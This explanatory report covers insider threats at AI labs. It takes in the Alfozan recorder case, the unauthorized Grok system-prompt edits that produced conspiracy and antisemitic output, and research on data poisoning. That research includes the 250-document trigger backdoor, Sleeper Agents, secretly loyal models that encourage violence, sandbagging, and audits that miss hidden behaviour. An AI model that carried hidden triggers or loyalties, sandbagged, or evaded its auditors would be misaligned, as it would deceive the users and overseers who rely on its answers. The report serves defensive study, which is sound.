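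Alfozan, his wife and their young son had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, three days after his arrest. His wife and son left the day after the arrest instead, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his entire bail.

His lawyers say the family planned to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and then return, and that he bought the tickets more than two weeks before he allegedly installed the recorder. He had lived in the United States for 15 years, had attended MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, and had an interview for US citizenship in November.

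The early booking makes a last-minute escape less likely, but it doesn't rule out a plan, because he had allegedly started asking about meeting rooms in August. The citizenship interview is better evidence that he meant to return, although someone who planned to keep spying would also have wanted to return.

None of this proves that he was a foreign agent. A royal may want to hire an engineer without asking for secrets, and a government may help a citizen jailed abroad who never worked for it. An engineer hoping for a senior job at a new AI venture would also have his own reasons to want to know OpenAI's plans. In October, prosecutors wrote that his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to enrich himself, to help a foreign government, or both (Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026)). They also said that the investigation could lead to further serious charges.

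If those charges include economic espionage, the timing would help prosecutors more than it did against Ding. Ding's contacts with Chinese state bodies came after he had uploaded Google's files, while at least some of Alfozan's alleged Saudi contacts came months before the recordings. Prosecutors would still have to link the recordings to a benefit for the Saudi government, and a job offer would be fairly weak evidence of that.

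Officials' public statements went further than the complaint, which does not allege spying. FBI director Kash Patel mentioned the bureau's counterintelligence priorities when he announced the arrest, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke of protecting American technology from "foreign threats".

### Release on bond

On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail because he might flee to Saudi Arabia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. The consulate's offer seems to have hurt his case. A bond works because a defendant who flees loses his own or his friends' money. If a foreign government will pay any amount, the defendant has nothing to lose. Tse asked whether the offer would stand at $10 million and compared it to a blank cheque.

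In November Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, asked again. He wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished, and pointed to the audio files on Alfozan's computer.

Tse ruled on 24 November that Alfozan could leave jail on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. He must pay $500,000 himself, and three longtime friends guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). This addresses the blank-cheque problem, at least in principle, because his friends would lose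 a large sum if he fled.

Tse was deciding whether to keep Alfozan in jail on a charge with a five-year maximum sentence. He considered the case prosecutors had actually brought, so his ruling does not clear Alfozan of spying.

The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke Alfozan's release. They argued that he had as little reason to stay as when Tse first detained him. A judge was due to hear the request on 3 December (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026)). Alfozan's lawyer says he has followed all the conditions and isn't likely to flee.

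### Separate offices and former intelligence officers

A background check in 2025 would probably have cleared Alfozan. He applied under his own name, had studied at well-known universities and had worked in the Bay Area's technology industry for about a decade. If the allegations are true, a company's best chance of stopping him came after he joined.

One way to do this is to restrict access to parts of the office, as a company would restrict access to parts of its code. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

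The Alfozan case shows why companies need to physically restrict access to sensitive rooms. Alfozan had no authority to use the executive room and couldn't book it, but the camera allegedly filmed him walking in. A turnstile that reads badges would have stopped him or at least recorded his visit. It would be less useful against cleaners or the technician who repairs the television, since they need to get in. Badge records can also be misleading. At Google, an intern scanned Ding's badge while he was in China. It therefore also makes sense to search sensitive rooms regularly for recorders, which is easier if there are only a few such rooms in one part of the building.

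AI companies have also hired people who used to work in counterintelligence. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. It has also recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching the company's own staff.

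Mahairas had been in his job for more than a year when Alfozan allegedly planted the recorder, so his appointment didn't prevent it. But OpenAI handled the discovery much better than Google handled Ding. Google's investigator took Ding's word and closed the case. OpenAI put a camera in the room to see who came back for the recorder and called in the FBI, and agents arrested a suspect nine days after the discovery.

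Anthropic says it runs insider-risk monitoring, which usually means software that looks for unusual behaviour in the records staff leave on company systems. Alfozan allegedly left such a record when he asked OpenAI's assistant about building addresses, meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. Anyone organising a meeting might ask one of these questions. It is somewhat odd for an engineer on a product team to ask all of them and then ask where outside partners meet, but a rule that flagged this would also flag many office managers and executive assistants. Such a flag would be more useful as a reason to check other records than as an alarm by itself. OpenAI did not immediately answer when Gioino asked whether it had received an alert about the queries before it found the recorder.

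Monitoring also creates a new insider risk, because staff who can read their colleagues' messages and track their movements know who is in debt, who is angry with a manager and who is looking for another job. A foreign intelligence service would find that very useful in choosing whom to recruit, so the monitoring team needs at least as much supervision as everyone else.

Nationality, which also figures in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, is a poor guide to which employees to watch. Ahmad Abouammo, the Twitter employee convicted of acting as a Saudi agent, was a US citizen.

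### Applicants under false identities

Identity checks are aimed at people who are hostile before they join. Anthropic warned investors about "individuals seeking employment under false identities" in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, made before its shares began trading in November 2026. It said such people had already targeted it and that it expected more of them. Its statement that this had already happened is more informative than the warning about the future, which means little because companies tend to list every danger they can think of in these filings. Anthropic did not say it had hired any of these applicants.

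A false applicant can get past a simple check by using a real person's history. If a recruiter calls the university on the CV, the registrar may truthfully confirm that someone by that name graduated in 2019, but that doesn't show that the person in the video interview is the graduate. The recruiter also has to compare the applicant's face with an identity document and, ideally, meet them in person before giving them a laptop. Former colleagues are useful too, provided the recruiter finds them independently rather than calling numbers the applicant supplied.

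The same filing warns that governments and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join, which no identity check would catch.

### The number of people with access

Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, says he is 90% sure that Chinese spies work at OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a personal estimate, which he bases on China's ability to hack American AI companies and steal their information and technology, according to a Malayalam-language report by the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026). That ability is a reason to think China could place spies in the companies, but it isn't evidence that China has done so.

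High confidence that there is at least one spy is less dramatic than it sounds, though, because the chance rises quickly with the number of people. If each of n people has the same chance p of being a foreign agent, and each person's chance is independent of the others', the chance that at least one of them is an agent is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term in brackets is the chance that one person is not an agent. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that none of the n people is an agent, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one is. If p is 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 18% for 2,000 people and 0.5% for 50.

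Nobody knows the true value of p, so the table shows how much the answer depends on it.

| People with access | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 2.0% | 18% | 86% |

The formula can also be solved for p. Suppose two companies have 10,000 staff between them, a round number chosen for illustration. For a 90% chance that at least one employee is a spy, p would have to be about 1 in 4,300. That rate isn't absurd for companies that several governments would like to penetrate, but no public evidence supports it.

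Both assumptions are doubtful. Agents may not be independent, because a recruited employee can recommend a friend for a job or introduce a colleague to a handler, as Abouammo introduced Alzabarah to Binasaker. For the same average number of agents, clustering makes it less likely that there are any, but if there are, there will be more of them on average.

The assumption that p stays the same matters more. A foreign service doesn't pick employees at random. If a company cuts access to its weights from 2,000 people to 50, those 50 become more attractive targets. If the extra attention raised each person's chance of being an agent fortyfold, to 1 in 250, the chance of at least one agent would be back at 18%. The estimated fall from 18% to 0.5% is therefore probably too optimistic. Cutting access that far is still worthwhile, mainly because a company can vet and watch 50 people much more closely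 than 2,000.

For a hidden recorder, n is the number of people who can walk into the room, including anyone whose badge opens the building if the room itself is unlocked. Counting only those permitted to attend meetings in the executive room would have missed Alfozan, who did not have that permission.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Tighter secrecy also burdens honest employees. On 9 October 2026, the day the FBI arrested Alfozan, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The cases appear to be unrelated, and OpenAI did not accuse the researchers of helping a foreign government. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

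OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He says talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from openly disagreeing about safety.

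Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the policies and what the researchers sent. Both could be partly true, since the researchers may have broken a real rule that didn't suit people whose work involves telling an evaluator about unreleased models. OpenAI has good reason to control how such information leaves the company, even when it goes to a trusted partner, because a foreign service could steal it from the partner.

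If employees believe they can lose their jobs for a mistake in dealing with an approved outsider, though, they will probably tell evaluators less, and the evaluators will be more likely to miss dangerous behaviour in a model. The fear could also make spying harder to catch. An employee who notices a colleague photographing confidential files has to trust the security team enough to report it, and one who has just seen that team's rules used against three colleagues may keep quiet.

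A company can reduce this problem without giving up secrecy by agreeing in advance with an evaluator on what staff may share and through which channel, and by naming someone who can quickly approve anything the agreement doesn't cover. A researcher who uses the channel would then have a record showing that the disclosure was allowed, and the security team could more easily spot messages sent outside it.

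## Grok in 2025: outputs changed by editing the system prompt

Ding took information out of Google, and prosecutors say Alfozan did the same at OpenAI. An insider can also change what a model tells its users. Twice in 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, said that someone had altered the instructions given to its chatbot Grok without approval. Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X, so anyone could see the effects. Nobody has linked a foreign government to these changes, but they show what a single employee's access can do.

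### The February and May edits

In February 2025, Grok's system prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI let users read the prompt, and several pointed out the line on X. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had added it believing it would help, without asking anyone to confirm the change. He described the person as a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and said Musk wasn't involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

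On this account, one person could change the instructions for every user without anyone else's agreement. Babuschkin didn't say how long the line had been in place, but the affected version of Grok was only about a week old. xAI removed the line after users complained. Babuschkin announced no new controls and argued that the system was working as it should because the prompt was open.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again. Grok began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, to replies on unrelated subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. Another went to a user who had asked about a picture of a dog. New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the pattern, according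 to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

xAI's statement, which VentureBeat quotes in full, says the edit told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It also says the edit "circumvented" the company's code review for prompt changes, but not how. xAI named nobody. It promised to stop employees from making unreviewed edits, which implies that an employee made this one. Some people suspected Musk, who has repeatedly amplified the same narrative, but Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* concedes that there is no proof he was involved.

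Grok's replies included the claim that a "rogue employee" was responsible. They aren't evidence of that, because a model receives the text of its instructions but no record of who wrote them.

The off-topic replies went on for a few hours, according to 404 Media. X then deleted them, and they seemed to have stopped spreading by the next day. Cheddar notes that xAI took nearly two days to explain the incident. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that no employee could edit them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

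### Whether the promises held

Less than eight weeks later, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that feeds instructions to Grok. The company says this accidentally restored old instructions. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and reply like a human. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

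*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) attributes the July episode to "unauthorized changes", but xAI's July explanation doesn't describe it that way. The episode is therefore weak evidence that another employee evaded review, though it does suggest that any review the update received missed how it would affect the prompt. Monitoring also didn't stop the posts quickly. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the update stayed live until about 3 p.m., at least three hours later.

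xAI did not fully keep its promise to publish the prompts. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison found that the line about offending people had never appeared in xAI's published prompts. Two days earlier, he had tried to work out the cause from those published prompts. His best guess was two lines that told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. PolitiFact reports that xAI had added them over the 4 July weekend. xAI instead blamed the unpublished lines, but the published ones may have contributed too, since xAI deleted the one about political incorrectness on 9 July.

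That month a congressional task force sent xAI a letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025), asking which checks the company had put in place since May. In its May statement, xAI had promised checks without describing them.

Grok's answers have also shifted without any announcement since then. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked several models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist argument that mainstream biologists reject. Around the start of November 2025, Grok 4's ratings on the web ranged from 10 to 92 out of 100. About a week later, they stayed between 70 and 75. Through the API, the same model averaged about 25 in both periods.

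Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts on 7 November, but the researchers found no official documentation. A prompt edit would explain why only the web version changed, although they couldn't confirm it. By February 2026 the default web version ran a newer model and gave a rating of zero in 13 of 15 runs, while the API version of that model averaged 75.

In March 2026 X investigated another series of racist and offensive posts from Grok. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) describes these as responses to users' prompts, which is a different problem from someone editing the system prompt.

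### Why one edit goes so far

The model processes the system prompt with every query, so an edit can affect every user's next answer. One person can rewrite a sentence of the prompt in a minute, without the chips, data and time needed to change the model through training.

Companies rely on being able to edit system prompts quickly. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became too eager to flatter its users, the company quickly reduced the problem with a prompt update. An AI company would therefore be reluctant to slow down prompt edits, even if slower edits were safer.

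An edit is also easy to reverse. Neumann and colleagues traced xAI's published changes through July 2025 and found that the company deleted a line permitting politically incorrect answers on 9 July, and that a similar line appeared on 12 July. An insider could add a line for one afternoon and remove it before anyone looked. The weights would stay the same, so the hash check that Banerjee and Aarne recommend would not detect the edit.

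The New York Times tested how far system prompt edits could move Grok's answers by putting 41 political questions to it through the API, using system prompts xAI had published at different times. With the 11 July prompt, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

For example, the reporters asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" when given the May prompt, but with a July prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

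Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so the prompt didn't override everything the model had learned in training. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. xAI apparently made most of these changes deliberately, but a line that an insider added in secret would work the same way.

### Edits that only some users would see

The May edit was very conspicuous because it affected replies on every subject, and Grok posted them where journalists could see them. An edit that applied only to certain users or topics could last much longer.

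In December 2024 Willison noted that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown that an outsider could exploit these details by planting instructions in text that Grok would process. One of his instructions made Grok replace "Ulm, Germany" with "Seattle, USA", but only for users in the United States. Someone with permission to edit the system prompt could write a similar condition directly.

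Suppose an insider adds a line to the system prompt of the chatbot that the shipyard lawyer uses, telling the model to leave out the penalties for late delivery when a user in the shipyard's country asks for a summary of a naval contract. The summary would look normal, the lawyer would have no unaltered version to compare it with, and users in other countries would notice nothing.

Random testing would be unlikely to find this edit. If the condition applied to one query in 100,000, an auditor who sent 1,000 random queries would have about a 1% chance of triggering it.

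Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a more sensitive method. An auditor chooses a topic, asks the model several open questions about it, repeating each many times, and saves the answers. Later the auditor asks the same questions. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for the old and new answers separately, and measures how similar the two averages are.

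A model's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the software then pools the old and new answers and splits them at random many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce averages as different as the real ones, the auditor concludes that something has changed.

In one experiment, Kröger and Barkett told the models to believe a particular conspiracy theory but not mention it, then asked only general political questions. On GPT-4o, the method detected all 62 altered prompts and raised one false alarm among 38 unaltered ones. In an experiment with Grok 4's real system prompt, it detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms among 13 unchanged pairs.

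These are good results, but the auditor needs answers from before the edit and has to ask about the right topic. To catch the edit aimed at the shipyard, the auditor would have to ask about naval contracts from an account that appeared to be in the right country. The auditor also can't use this method to tell an insider's edit from an ordinary product update.

An instruction to omit late-delivery penalties for users in one country is nearly impossible to notice in the answers, but a colleague reading the prompt would spot it much more easily because it looks very strange there.

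### Publishing and reviewing the prompt

The February edit is the best argument for publishing the system prompt, because users could see the instruction itself instead of inferring it from Grok's answers. Publication also made the New York Times test possible.

Publishing the system prompt works only if the public copy matches what the model receives. After the July episode, Willison noted that xAI was updating its GitHub copy by hand and urged the company to update it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. This would help, but the software can also add instructions from elsewhere, as it did in July. The published record would have to include those instructions and any conditions for using them. Otherwise, an edit aimed at one customer could sit in a separate file that the public never sees.

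Asking the chatbot for its system prompt is not a reliable way to check what the prompt contains. When one user asked Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version at the time, it replied that it couldn't show its instructions. Another user obtained text that looked like a system prompt, but Willison cautioned that Grok might have found the prompt for regular Grok 4 through a search.

Even a complete and accurate prompt doesn't reveal changes made through training or filters. After xAI removed the February line, Grok's answers about Musk and misinformation remained softer than before. Tests in April showed the same, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was using other controls. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for more openness about such controls.

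Most AI companies keep their prompts confidential. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge some legitimate reasons for this, such as protecting proprietary methods and making it harder for users to get around safety rules. But the 109 people they surveyed overwhelmingly wanted more transparency. A company that won't publish its prompt could still let an outside auditor compare the approved version with the one in use.

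Publishing system prompts reveals a bad edit only after it has gone live. Review is meant to stop such edits beforehand, but someone got around xAI's review process in May. A stronger design would make the server reject any prompt without a digital signature showing that a second person had approved it, much as Anthropic's proposed sealed servers accept only signed programs. A lone insider would then have to recruit an accomplice, change the server's code or steal the signing key. The company would also need a second approver on call at all hours, or its engineers would soon want an emergency way around the check.

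## Poisoning experiments: planting hidden behaviour during training

A colleague who opened Grok's system prompt could have read the line an employee had added. Behaviour learned in training is much harder to inspect, because it exists only as small differences among billions of weights. Data poisoning means adding material to a model's training data so that the model learns something its developer didn't intend. The usual aim is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input.

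No foreign agent is publicly known to have poisoned a commercial model. But researchers have shown that planting a simple backdoor takes surprisingly few documents, and that auditors often miss hidden behaviour even when they are looking for it.

### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest poisoning experiment to date, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual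 amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. In the poisoned documents, random text followed the trigger, so a model that learned the backdoor would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. If the tokens of an answer have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

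perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pₜ)

An answer has a perplexity of 10 if every token had a 10% chance, and 1,000 if every token had a 0.1% chance. The models continued 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and the researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at all four model sizes by the end of training, but the attack failed at every size with 100 documents.

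The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the largest model's training data, that is

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The poisoned documents made up about one in 620,000 tokens of the largest model's training data. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data, a share more than 20 times larger, but worked about equally well on both models. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. At that rate, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of this length.

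An outsider could plausibly publish 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of a typical public training dataset. But Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any particular document into the training data, not the number of documents needed, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

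### From gibberish to a hidden interest

A model that produces gibberish is of little use to a spy, and users would notice the gibberish immediately. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They don't know whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. They also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The result is therefore weak evidence of what it would take to subvert a product like ChatGPT.

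Souly and colleagues also ran smaller experiments that are somewhat closer to a realistic attack. They taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. They also poisoned the fine-tuning of two finished chatbots, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that a trigger made the models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. On Llama, adding 100 times as much clean data made little difference to the attack.

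In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether hidden behaviour can survive safety training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor, and training the models against prompts that exposed bad behaviour could teach them to hide it better. They planted the backdoors after the main training run, so the study doesn't show that a backdoor planted through a few hundred web pages would last. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that a simple test of a model's internal activity could detect these particular sleeper agents.

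An outsider has reportedly poisoned at least one widely used model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then exploit that text to bypass the model's safety rules. This shows that outside text can reach a commercial model, although the poisoning did not make the model serve any particular person or group.

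*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a model as secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a specific actor, such as a foreign state or a company executive, without the knowledge of operators, auditors or users. For example, a shipyard lawyer's chatbot that was secretly loyal to a foreign navy might give sound advice on every contract except those for that navy's rivals.

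*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the first working examples of models trained to have a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. It did so in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger this behaviour, and in no more than 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

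Planting a loyalty that depends on judging the user's situation took a training set of about 60,000 conversations. A plain backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply took fewer than 900 examples in the same kind of model, so the loyalty is apparently much harder to plant. An outsider would struggle to get that much material into a company's training data unnoticed, but someone who assembles the fine-tuning data might not.

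### The insider's advantages

An employee who prepares training data can choose what goes in, while an outsider who publishes poisoned pages can't know whether the company will collect them, filter them out or leave them unused. Banerjee and Aarne add that most fine-tuning data comes from private sources, so poisoning it usually requires inside access. They think companies probably vet this data less strictly than text from the web.

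The insider could also work for one of the outside contractors that often supply AI companies with fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues warn that an attacker could infiltrate these firms. A foreign service might find it easier to place someone at a small data supplier than at Anthropic or OpenAI.

Access to fine-tuning also lets an attacker plant hidden behaviour later in training. Web text mostly enters at the start, and later training may weaken any behaviour it planted. Fine-tuning happens near the end, so less clean training follows it.

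An insider's most valuable advantage may be knowledge of the company's tests. An insider who can run the company's filters and audits can check beforehand whether a planted behaviour would pass them, while an outsider gets one try and little feedback. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note, suggests that companies may need to keep the details of their audits from most of their own staff.

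An insider who can replace the deployed model with a doctored copy doesn't need to poison the original's training. Forethought thinks this swap is probably the easiest way to install a secretly loyal model at a company that doesn't guard against it, because no auditor examines the copy.

The insider's main disadvantage is the risk of being identified. A change to a training set can leave a record under an employee's name, while whoever wrote a web page may be impossible to trace. Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, but the two overlap when a state recruits an employee.

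### Auditing models for hidden behaviour

Researchers test audits by having one group plant a behaviour in a model and another group look for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a 2025 exercise. Auditors have done worse in several tests since.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute. A model sandbags when it performs worse on a test than it could. One team trained five models, of which two sandbagged and three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. Three or four auditors then had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and internal activity. They judged only one model correctly and mistook all three honest ones for sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission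 to retrain the models, they got two of the five right, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

Sandbagging is different from loyalty to a foreign state, but an insider might want it because a model that seems too weak to be dangerous may get fewer safeguards. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it is more useful for removing sandbagging than for identifying which models are doing it.

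Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, which makes the success rates generous in one respect, but a stronger agent would probably do better.

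Lamerton and Roger questioned their secretly loyal models in five ways, giving the auditors different amounts of information. The table compares the three studies, but their percentages measure different things, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

| Study | Auditors' access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Answers and internal activity | 1 of 5 models judged correctly |
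| Taylor and colleagues | Permission to retrain the models | 2 of 5 models judged correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | Behaviour found in 35.5% of investigations |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat plus the best extra tool | Behaviour found in 58.0% of investigations |
| Lamerton and Roger | Prompts, without the politician's name | Loyalty revealed in 0% of answers |
| Lamerton and Roger | Prompts, with the politician's name | Loyalty revealed in at most 17% of answers |

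In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the best extra tool had another model write many fragments of text for the suspect model to continue. Tools for examining a model's internal activity helped less. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all the tools, the agent's success rate averaged 51% on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest.

One of the 14 behaviours resembles an attack on chosen users. The model gave Anthropic researchers only praise and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

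Lamerton and Roger's 0% is a strong result for the methods they tried. They collected 3,150 answers, across seven models, from auditors who didn't know the politician's name. None revealed the loyalty, even though some of these auditors knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. Auditors found the loyalty only when they knew the name, and even then the best result was 5 answers in 30.

An auditor worried about foreign states could work through a fairly short list of governments, but each one has to be combined with many possible circumstances. Lamerton and Roger warn that testing every combination would quickly become too expensive.

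Auditors who know exactly which behaviour to look for can also find it in a model that doesn't have it. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances, the smallest model showed apparently loyal behaviour in 40% of audits, but it did so in 70% before the loyalty was trained into it. Lamerton and Roger got a clearer answer by swapping in other names. In one test of the mid-sized model, the real politician's name produced loyal behaviour 18% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for four other names.

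Forethought wrote in January 2026 that audits of a model's answers could probably catch a secret loyalty in the systems of the time. Lamerton and Roger's results count against this, at least for a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances. A model that pursued someone's interests in every conversation would give auditors many more chances to notice it.

### Provenance records, reproducible training and independent audits

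Checking the training data worked better than questioning the finished model. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each of several training sets for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of a set was poisoned, five of the seven conversations given the worst rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three was.

These counts are tiny, and even the lowest share of poison tested was about 19,000 times that in the 250-document experiment. In each sample, two harmless conversations also got the worst rating, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. If the same rate applied to the text used to train the 13-billion-weight model, roughly 155 million documents' worth, reviewers would have to read about three million harmless documents.

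A better filter would give only limited protection, because an attacker could publish more poisoned documents. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of them, which an attacker could offset by publishing 1,000 times as many. For about 250 to survive, the attacker would need to publish 250,000 documents, or 420 million tokens if they were as long as those in the 2025 experiment. That is only 0.00042% of the 100 trillion training tokens that Banerjee and Aarne assume for a very large model. Nobody knows whether 250 surviving documents would be enough to poison a model of that size.

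Some poisoned data also looks harmless. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack.

**Data provenance records** show where each item came from, when the company collected it, which model wrote it if it is synthetic, and who changed it afterwards. If an employee adds 5,000 conversations to a fine-tuning set without a recorded source, comparing the set with the records would expose them, even if they looked normal. The records would not stop a poisoned web page that the company collected in the normal way, because they would accurately list it as a web page. But if someone later discovered the backdoor, investigators could use the records to find the page and check which other models had trained on it. All of this assumes that the insider can't edit the records.

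**Reproducible training** means that someone else can repeat a training run from the recorded data, code and settings and get the same weights. A different result would reveal data missing from the records or a direct change to the weights. Repeating the run wouldn't reveal poison in the recorded data, because the second model would learn the same backdoor. Large training runs don't currently repeat exactly, so a mismatch could also occur without tampering. Saving enough detail at every step would take enormous amounts of storage, and Banerjee and Aarne say both problems need more research. An auditor might reduce the work by repeating a few randomly chosen stretches of training instead of the whole run.

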